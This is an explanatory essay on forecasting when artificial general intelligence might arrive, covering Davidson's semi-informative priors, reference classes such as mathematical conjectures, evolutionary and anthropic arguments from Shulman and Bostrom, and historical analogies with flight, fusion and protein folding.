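A calendar year is a crude unit for counting trials, since far more people work on AI now than in 1957. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as a trial. He relies on a standard economic model in which each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. He also assumes that every 1% rise in technology is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI.

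He also considered counting each researcher-year as a trial. Because the number of researchers grows exponentially, this would put most of the probability in a short period, such as around fifty years after the start, and there is no reason to favour fifty years over thirty or seventy. After a thousand years of failure, a forecaster would also be just as hopeful about the next year as before.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so a field growing at that pace can serve as the typical field, where a year of work counts as one trial. The number of AI papers has grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half trials. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had therefore made about 160 failed trials, and they would make about 40 more by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

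A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson starts from the amount of computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, computation was 100 billion times cheaper, and training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. He expected computation to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and assumed that the largest run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion.

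To compare computation with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, and the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The table converts each measure into typical years and applies the formula with *k* = 300.

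| What counts as a trial | Typical years of failure, 1957–2020 | Typical years still to come, 2021–2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Research effort | about 160 | about 40 | 8% |
| Computation, if the largest run costs $100 million | about 190 | about 37 | 7% |
| Computation, if the largest run costs $100 billion | about 190 | about 69 | 12% |

Counting effort adds failures to the past as well as trials to the future, so the chance rises less than one might expect. Davidson's central figure for computation is 15%, higher than either in the table, because he also averages in some models with rough estimates of AGI's computation needs based on the human brain and evolution. Two of these models start counting failures only very recently, so they include few failures.

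Davidson's overall estimate gives 30% weight to each of calendar time, research and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then updates those weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020, which gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036, 1%, starts from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores computation and gives impossibility a 20% weight. His high estimate for 2036, 18%, starts from 1/100, gives most of the weight to research and computation, and mostly counts failures from 2000.

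All of these figures are estimates as of the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6%. His method would therefore give a starting estimate below 5% today, unless research and computation have grown faster than he assumed.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Almost everything depends on *k*, which Davidson gets from four reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate. In a shorter version, Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he says he deliberately picked some classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones.

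| Reference class | What it implies for the first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
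| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He doesn't combine these with a formula. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, picks 1/300, and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

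The reference class Davidson trusts most rests on eleven scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. His supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. This is a sensible class for AGI, which about forty organisations were actively pursuing when he wrote. But a list of achievements leaves out efforts that haven't succeeded, such as the fusion power plant, which physicists have pursued for decades. Davidson's cautious estimate allows for this by assuming that only a quarter of such efforts succeed within a hundred years, but that figure is a guess, because nobody has compiled a matching list of failures.

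Many people think AGI is unlikely because it would be such a big change, and big changes are indeed rare. Davidson estimates how rare by using transformative technologies as a reference class. He supposes that two developments on this scale have happened so far, and that the chance of one in any period is proportional to the technological progress made in it. AGI is only one of the ways a transformation could happen, so its chance in any year must be lower than that of a transformation in general. The logic is fine, but two is a tiny sample, and Davidson admits that there may have been no past developments as large as AGI.

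The technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 are a check on the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the formula will predict that many of them arrive in the next decade. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in that time, so he caps the first-trial probability. He puts very little trust in the exact cap.

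### How a base rate breaks

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but also the one Davidson trusts least. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) describes how the research project AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the date each was proposed and, if it had been settled, the date of that too. The project then used the method that medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Open conjectures count as survivors, so they stay in the calculation.

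The share of conjectures still open halved about every 117 years. This implies that a given conjecture had a 1 − 2^(−1/117) chance of being settled in a given year, or about 0.6%, which is Davidson's figure of 1/170. The decline was close to exponential, so a conjecture that had been open for two centuries was about as likely to be settled in the next year as one posed a week earlier.

Bergal warns that the list is probably biased. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make conjectures look easier than they are. They may also remember the hardest ones best, which would make conjectures look harder. Davidson cautions that proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

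Even so, a mathematician in 2020 could have used the figure with some confidence to predict how many famous conjectures would be settled in the next ten years, and the prediction would have failed within six years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats the summer of 2025 as the turning point in AI's mathematical ability. In mid-2026 Nature reported that an OpenAI chatbot had solved a problem Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier, and AI settled far more famous problems that autumn.

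Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give a way to measure the break. From 652 open problems left by Erdős, Bloom chose 68 for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Several AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems. At 1/170 a year, mathematicians would settle about 0.4 of these 68 problems annually, so two of them would take about five years. One model did it in a single run through the list, for at most about $20,000. (The comparison is rough, since Erdős's problems may be easier than the conjectures that make it onto Wikipedia.)

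The old half-life of conjectures fairly measured how quickly human mathematicians, in their usual numbers and with their usual tools, resolved them. It stopped being useful when something else started proving theorems. Nobody could have predicted this from the data, which followed a smooth curve. A forecaster who uses a base rate is assuming that the process it describes will continue.

One fix is to count attempts instead of years, as Davidson does with research and computation. If ten times as many serious attempts take place each year and each has the same chance as before, the half-life falls from 117 years to about 12. Another is to ignore all failures from before the change. For AGI, this makes very little difference. With *k* = 300 and a count that starts at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/309, or 3.2%, instead of 2.6%.

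AI now does some of the work of AI research, so the base rate for AGI could break in the same way. The formula is easier to use here as odds:

odds of success within *m* trials = *m*/(*k* + *n* − 1)

Doubling the pace of future research doubles *m* and therefore doubles the odds, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would. If research continued for ten years at the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated, the odds would rise from 10/369 to 17/369, a probability of 4.4%. Reaching even odds by 2036 would take 369 trials in ten years, or research at 37 times the normal pace. People who think AGI is about as likely as not by then must therefore expect an enormous acceleration, reject a first-trial probability near 1/300, or rely on evidence about the AI systems themselves. Most of them rely on that evidence, which is reasonable because Davidson's method deliberately leaves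 it out.

### Choosing between rival classes

AGI belongs to many reference classes at once, and asking which is the right one doesn't help. Davidson's reviewers proposed others, including very hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. A person who groups AGI with immortality will get a tiny probability, lower than if they had grouped it with the Moon landing.

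The record can settle some of these disputes. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures in a row would be 12% if 1/10 were right, 61% if 1/100 were right and 94% if 1/1000 were right. By the end of 2020, the forecaster should therefore have shifted the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%, which gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036. If the weights had stayed equal, the chance would be 9.5%.

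The failures have almost ruled out 1/10, but they favour 1/1000 over 1/100 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Those two values are the ends of Davidson's range, so seventy years of history have done little to settle the disagreement that matters most, and it will still be unsettled in 2036.

Testing the reference classes on other inventions would help more. Davidson suggests listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be the century's greatest and checking how well his method would have forecast them, but he left this for future work. A forecaster should also choose a class before working out what it implies, because anyone can find a class to justify the number they had in mind. For example, someone who wants a low probability can always compare AI with alchemy.

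### Whether there was ever a first trial

The sharpest criticism of the method concerns its idea of a trial. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 illustrated explanation of Davidson's work, called the method useless. This reader argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention had essentially no chance, and that the chance stayed close to zero until people understood the prerequisites, after which success quickly became almost inevitable. A model that assumes the same chance every year gets this completely wrong, and the "first trial" has no clear meaning.

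Another reader answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb. Carbonised cotton thread worked, and it would have worked just as well if he had tried it near the beginning, so each filament was a trial with a similar chance of success. The critic replied that Edison came near the end of a much longer history. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked for centuries. By Edison's time, people had been making short-lived electric lights since early in the nineteenth century, and somebody had patented an incandescent bulb about forty years before his. A constant chance of success per trial describes Edison's own search well, but not the whole history of the light bulb.

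The critic is right that Davidson's formula makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, which is silly. His partial answer is to suppose that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. With two achievements, each at 1/100, the chance of finishing both within a hundred years is still about 25%, but much less of it falls in the early decades. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The problem with the early years therefore matters little for a forecast made now.

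This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose someone is sure that exactly three remain, that they are independent, and that people have tried and failed at each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous starting point, each has a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, and the chance of all three is 0.8%. By 2120 the chance of all three is still only 22%. Independence is a severe assumption, though, because even if researchers had already managed 997 of a thousand pieces, those successes would not raise the estimated chance of achieving the last three.

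So a sceptic who can name what is missing has a much better argument than one who only points to seventy years of failure. If, as the critic suggests, inventions become nearly inevitable once their prerequisites are in place, the chance of human-level AI in the next few years depends on how close we are to having those prerequisites. Nobody can learn that by counting past failures.

### Putting weight on "impossible"

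The formula assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster who doubts this can give some weight to AGI being impossible and let the failures increase it. Davidson uses the example of a person who gives 20% to impossibility and 80% to Laplace's rule. Impossibility makes 64 failures certain. Laplace's rule gives them a probability of 1/65. By the end of 2020, the weight on impossibility should therefore be

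0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65) = 94%

Only 6% is left for Laplace's rule, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1.1%. (Replying to a reader, Davidson gave these figures as 92% and 1.6%, but the formula gives the ones here.)

Now suppose the person starts with the same 20% but replaces Laplace's rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The 64 failures have a 61% chance even if AGI is possible, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. That is more than five times the chance under Laplace's rule, even though the person started out less hopeful about each year. Laplace's rule gives AGI a high chance of arriving early if it is possible, so the 64 failures are stronger evidence that it is impossible.

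Davidson sees this as a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to go below 1/100. The 20% probability that human-level AI is impossible was only for illustration, and his central estimate is 10%. He keeps it small because human beings already show that a generally intelligent system can exist.

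## What the human brain proves

We know general intelligence can exist because billions of people have it. This makes the human brain an existence proof, an actual instance that shows something is possible. Most people who expect AGI rely on this proof somewhere in their argument.

People often cite the human brain as evidence for more than it supports. It was just as good an existence proof for human-level intelligence in 1956 as it is now, so anyone who cites it for AGI by 2030 could have cited it then for AGI by 1960. An argument for a particular date needs additional evidence.

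### From a brain to a date

The argument from the fact that people can think to a forecast that machines soon will has five steps. Chalmers (2010) discusses most of them in *The Singularity*, along with the people who dispute them.

| Step | Premise it adds | Who rejects or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is physical | Nothing outside physics affects what the brain does | Cartesian dualists, who believe that a non-physical mind helps to steer it |
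| A program could do what the brain does | Computation can reproduce the brain's behaviour | J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who deny that human thought is ordinary computation |
| So a machine could be intelligent | Reproducing the behaviour is enough | John Searle and Ned Block, who think that understanding might still be missing |
| Engineers can find such a machine | The search is within human ability | Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggests that the brain may be too complex to copy |
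| They will find it soon | The search is quick, and nothing interrupts it | Chalmers himself in 2010, for dates before 2040 |

The first step is the safest. Every other organ in the body is a system of parts that obey physical laws, and Chalmers thinks the evidence suggests the brain is too, though he doesn't consider this entirely settled. If Penrose is right about the second step, artificial intelligence could still be possible. He thinks the brain uses unusual physical processes, and engineers might learn to use them too. But the result would not be ordinary software, so AGI in the usual sense would be out of reach.

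Searle and Block's objection matters a great deal when asking whether a machine has a mind, but much less when forecasting AI. Chalmers sets it aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, and defining AGI by the tasks it can do has the same effect.

Chalmers supports the fourth step mainly with the idea of copying the brain. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. If the brain is a machine and people become able to emulate it, they will be able to make an AI without understanding why the brain works. This is the closest the argument comes to a recipe. The outline is clear (record how the cells connect and behave, then simulate them), but nobody can yet do this with a human brain.

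The copying argument is a much weaker guide to dates. When Chalmers says AI will arrive "before long", he means within centuries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's internal structure and a further century for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI from any route by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

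### If evolution could do it

A second argument relies on the fact that the brain evolved. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He compared this to flight, which birds had shown to be possible before people managed it.

Moravec argued that evolution and engineering face the same kind of problem. Finding the best arrangement of parts by trying every combination takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a design has twelve parts and each could be any of ten kinds, there are a trillion combinations. But if the parts form four groups of three that a designer can test separately, 4,000 attempts are enough. Evolution built in stages like this, from proteins to cells to organs to animals, and Moravec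 thought that human technology does the same orders of magnitude faster.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, responded to an earlier version of the essay in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He shared the general optimism but doubted most of the reasoning. Moravec believed that the main obstacle was slow computers, which were about a million times too weak, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also pointed out that people can design some things that could never have evolved. This helps the case for AI, since engineers have more options than evolution had, but it also means they can't expect to find the answer by studying animals. Moravec (2003) gave a later date, estimating that robots were retracing the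 evolution of intelligence about 10 million times faster than it first happened and would reach human scale before 2050.

Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then people can produce AI before long. Evolution had no foresight, so people who can plan should get there much faster. He later added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so any disagreement about miracles or extraordinary luck is now a disagreement with the first.

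Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took this apart more carefully and found two different arguments in it. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If that is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
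4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The premise about engineers needs separate support, since evolution can't show how good people are at solving problems. The argument also risks being circular, because someone confident enough in AI researchers to expect them to solve even problems that defeated evolution would not need the evolutionary argument.

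The premise still has some support. In slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution as setting an upper limit on how hard something is to achieve. Nuclear fission and supersonic flight were hard for evolution but fairly easy for people, who have theories and can search with a purpose. If planned search is usually much faster than random mutation, then people should be able to achieve what evolution did with difficulty well below that limit.

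Shulman and Bostrom's other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that breed and select candidate solutions. It keeps the first two premises but replaces the claim about engineers' cleverness with the claim that people will soon have computers fast enough to run, within a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce human intelligence. They could then evolve an AI.

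Both versions fail if evolving intelligence was extraordinarily hard. That may look like a strange worry, given that it happened.

### Nobody lives on a planet where it failed

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", there are many simple ways to build a mind, a smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces it. For comparison, the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms.

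Under either possibility, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, because the planets where it failed have nobody to ask it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave observers.

Under both hypotheses, anyone who checks whether intelligence evolved on their own planet is certain to find that it did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and this finding should not change their mind.

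Shulman's slides compare the evolution of intelligence with that of sonar in bats and dolphins. Suppose one theory implies that sonar evolves on 1% of living planets and another implies 90%. Intelligent observers could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should now be about 99% sure of the second. The same reasoning would be wrong for intelligence, because observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet however rare it is elsewhere.

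### Two ways to count observers

This reasoning assumes a view about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about which view is right. Shulman and Bostrom consider the two leading positions.

The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, or from some suitable group of them. The self-indication assumption is the further claim that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist.

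In their example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A person wakes up, learns all this, and discovers that they are in one of the first ten rooms.

With self-sampling alone, the person starts at even odds. Everybody would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so learning that they are in one of those rooms favours heads by 100 to 1 and raises the probability of heads to 100/101. With self-indication added, the person starts by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the room number then brings them back to even odds.

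Shulman's slides use an easier example to show why someone might accept self-indication. A radio station tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Someone whose phone rings has good reason to think the coin landed tails.

Self-sampling leaves the selection effect in place. If the group is everybody who belongs to an evolved civilisation, all of them find that intelligence evolved, however hard it was. Self-indication removes the effect almost completely. There should be 10^1000 times as many observers like us if Non-hard Intelligence is true, so a person who began undecided should favour it by 10^1000 to 1. Even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

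If intelligence evolved very easily, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's life, and aliens might have settled the Earth before humans existed. Humans arrived after 4.5 billion years and see no aliens, which suggests that evolving intelligence is of intermediate difficulty. Future civilisations might also run huge numbers of simulated people, which complicates the estimate because a few civilisations could then produce nearly all the observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-indication assumption, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nothing like as rare as 1 in 10^1000.

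Many people will be suspicious of this argument because its conclusion hardly depends on any fact about evolution. Self-indication also has consequences that few would accept elsewhere. For example, anyone who gives even the slightest probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but someone who adopts it only for questions about AI is choosing a rule for the answer it gives. It is safer to see how much of the argument holds without it.

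### What octopuses, crows and elephants add

Intelligence that evolved separately in other animals is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because selection effects guarantee only that observers will find it in their own ancestry.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted by Hoffmann, writes that "evolution built minds twice over". The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster sealed inside a fishbowl with a cork. It probes the bowl and returns to its lair several times, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

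Crows and ravens split from our line about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago. According to Moravec, elephants wearing bells have stuffed the bells with mud so they could steal bananas at night.

How much this evidence should change a person's mind depends on where they thought the difficulty might lie. For example, someone might give 50% to intelligence being non-hard and divide the other 50% equally among three steps where evolution might have needed extraordinary luck: reaching the first nervous systems, getting from those to an animal as clever as a crow, and getting from there to humans. The evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants all but rules out the second possibility. The probability of non-hard intelligence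 then rises to 0.50 / 0.83, or about 60%, which is a useful but modest change.

Luck is difficult to rule out in the two remaining places. Nervous systems of the relevant kind evolved only once, so the first neurons could have been a lucky accident. So could some obscure feature that the wormlike ancestor passed on to all its descendants. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so getting there from the level of a crow might have required another very unlikely event.

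Evolution can appear to improve a mind steadily even when one step depended on luck. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a mind with two parts. Ordinary selection gradually improves one part. The other, which holds most of the complexity, appears suddenly by chance and replaces a crude substitute. Improvement before and after that step would look steady, and evidence from octopuses would not reveal that chance was involved.

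If evolution needed luck to produce the human brain, that matters for AI only where engineers face the same difficulty. If the difficult step was getting cells to live together as an animal, AI researchers can ignore it, because they already have computers. It would matter a great deal if the difficult step was finding a way to connect neurons that still works in a much bigger brain.

### Reading the clock

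The date at which humans appeared is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligence took a large fraction of the Earth's habitable life to evolve. He saw no reason why the typical time it takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter concluded that it was much longer, which means that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligent life.

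His explanation was that evolution had to get through a few hard steps on the way to intelligence, each of which would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, uses an example to explain what such steps look like afterwards. People have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everybody fails, but among the few who succeed, the two easy locks still take little time and the three hard ones each take about 15 minutes. Replacing the hardest lock with one that takes a million years on average would make no visible difference to these times.

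The time left over at the end of the hour also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. This makes it possible to estimate how many hard steps there were. If there were *n* of them, the chance that a lucky planet had finished them all by a fraction *f* of its habitable life is

*f*^*n*

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *f* is about 0.8.

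| Hard steps | Lucky planets where intelligence arrives as early as it did here |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

This rules out the idea that evolution depended on luck at hundreds of points. It also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. If there were seven, the first six would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect at most one hard step in that period.

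A single extremely hard step between apes and humans would be enough to undermine the optimistic case. The timing of evolutionary events can indicate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was, just as the times of a lock-picker who succeeded wouldn't show that one of the locks usually takes a million years to open. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would fit the table very well.

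Biologists and Earth scientists still disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Carter first proposed one or two, then reconsidered the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) because estimates of how long the Earth stays habitable had shortened. Watson defends the model in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) but reduces the number to two or three. He allows for about 1.5 billion years in which no further step could happen because the planet was still adjusting to the previous one. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen, for example, took hundreds of millions of years to change the atmosphere. He counts the emergence of humans as one of the unlikely steps because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

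Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Humans may have come late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them. Carter's dilemma disappears if the planet caused the delay.

They also doubt that events which seem to have happened only once were unlikely. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves only once, more than a billion years ago. Then biologists found an amoeba whose ancestors had independently done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had died out in the distant past, no one would know that it had happened twice.

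The same could be true of human intelligence. Other human species may have come close to it before ours took over their niche, which Mills and colleagues call having "pulled up the ladder". Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that a species that fills the world with its technology will usually have no equals, even if equals could evolve easily. Mills and colleagues say they offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. Watson counts the evolution of humans as a hard step, while Mills and colleagues think it need not be one, so the part of evolution that matters most for AI is still in dispute.

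Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection from selection effects can be "wholly or moderately defused", depending on how disputed questions about observers are settled. Self-indication defuses it wholly, while under self-sampling the evidence from animals and timing defuses it moderately. They stress that other challenges to the evolutionary argument remain. It is better to plan as if the objection is only moderately defused. Chalmers, who likes self-indication more than most, still gave evolution a secondary role in his reply and based his case mainly on copying the brain.

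### The price of replaying evolution

Supposing intelligence was not hard to evolve the first time, Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to evolve it again. They count only nervous systems, since engineers can skip everything evolution did before those existed.

One estimate of what it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems starts with insects, which make up much of the world's animal life. About 10^19 are alive at once. Giving each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous figure, makes 10^24 neurons, and another factor of ten for all other animals makes 10^25. Nervous systems have been evolving for less than a billion years, so running everything a billion times faster than life would replay the whole period within a year.

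The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS (floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, per second), and a more abstract one perhaps a few. An electrically realistic model needs about 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need thousands of times more.

The total is between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS, sustained for a year. (The lower figure looks too low, because the numbers above multiply to 10^34 even at 1 FLOPS per neuron.) The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, reached about 10^16 FLOPS. Affordable computers were becoming ten times faster roughly every 6.7 years, so reaching the lower figure would take 100 years and the higher nearly 190.

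This rules out evolving an AI in the near future by simulating every neuron that ever lived, but it doesn't rule out more efficient ways of evolving one. From an engineer's point of view, most of natural selection was wasted. Reliably lethal mutations kept appearing, much of the selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems, and intelligence often wasn't favored, since a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to grow. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set tests that gradually become harder.

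Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much this would save. It could be 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25.

| Saving over natural evolution | FLOPS needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10^31 to 10^44 |
| 10^5 times | 10^26 to 10^39 |
| 10^10 times | 10^21 to 10^34 |
| 10^25 times | 10^6 to 10^19 |

A machine from 2012 might have met the lowest estimate in the table, but no foreseeable machine would meet the highest. The range is so wide that it gives almost no help in predicting a date, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough to rescue this version of the argument.

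The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and a world for them to live in. A simple artificial world might be enough, and might even work better, but simulating a realistic one down to its atoms would be hopeless. Letting robots evolve in the real world instead could take millions of years. And if intelligence was hard to evolve, one replay of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce it, so the engineer would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

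The estimate also doesn't apply to methods that don't copy evolution. Laboratories today train their systems on data from humans, whose brains have already evolved, so they can succeed with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution needed. Some of these systems now prove theorems, which is good evidence that engineers can get past whatever separates crows from mathematicians, at least in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, because the systems learned from people.

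## Other things nature did first: flight, fusion and protein folding

The human brain is one of several things in nature that people have wanted to copy. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. The Sun shows that light atomic nuclei release enormous amounts of energy when they fuse. Living cells make proteins as long chains, and most of these chains fold into a precise shape within seconds. The history of these three efforts gives some idea of how long copying takes once people try, and of what holds them up. (For proteins, copying means working out on a computer what shape a chain will take.)

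| | Flight | Fusion power | Protein folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People knew of the natural example | In prehistory | In the 1920s, when astronomers suggested that the Sun runs on fusion | Around 1960, when experiments showed that the chain alone determines the shape |
| They understood how it works | Fixed wings in the early 1900s, flapping wings only partly even now | In the late 1930s | Not yet |
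| They made serious attempts | From the 1840s | From 1939 | From around 1960 |
| They first copied it | 1903 | 1952 in a bomb, 2022 in a laboratory | 2020 |
| The copy became useful | About 1909, when armies began buying aircraft | Not yet, except as a weapon | 2021–22 |

Physicists have understood the Sun's fusion for more than eighty years, yet fusion is the only one of the three that people have not reproduced in a useful, peaceful form. With proteins, good predictions came before understanding. Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) write in *How Do Proteins Fold?* that nobody has found the rules by which a chain's sequence leads it to its shape, even though computers now predict the finished shape well.

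Flight and protein prediction each took about sixty years from the first serious attempts, and fusion has taken 87 so far. People have been trying to build AGI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth conference. Based on these figures, AGI could be a slow case or about to succeed.

### An engine as strong as a bird

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines two people in the late 1800s arguing about how soon flying machines will arrive. Shorty thinks the key variables are the engine's power and weight, and expects people to be flying within a few years of an engine giving as much power per pound as bird muscle. Longs replies that birds flap, that they soar for miles without flapping, that nobody knows how they steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them.

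The same two people then argue about AI. Shorty now thinks the key variables are a neural network's size and training time, and that the milestone is a network as big as a human brain that trains for a human lifetime. When Kokotajlo wrote, the biggest network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Longs replies that brains learn differently from neural networks and need far fewer examples, and that nobody knows why.

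Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key to flight before he looked up any figures. Halfway through his first draft, he found that the ratio of the Wright brothers' motor was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of as many engines as possible, especially from before 1910. The ratio rose over the decades and reached that of bird muscle around the time the Wrights flew. He concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

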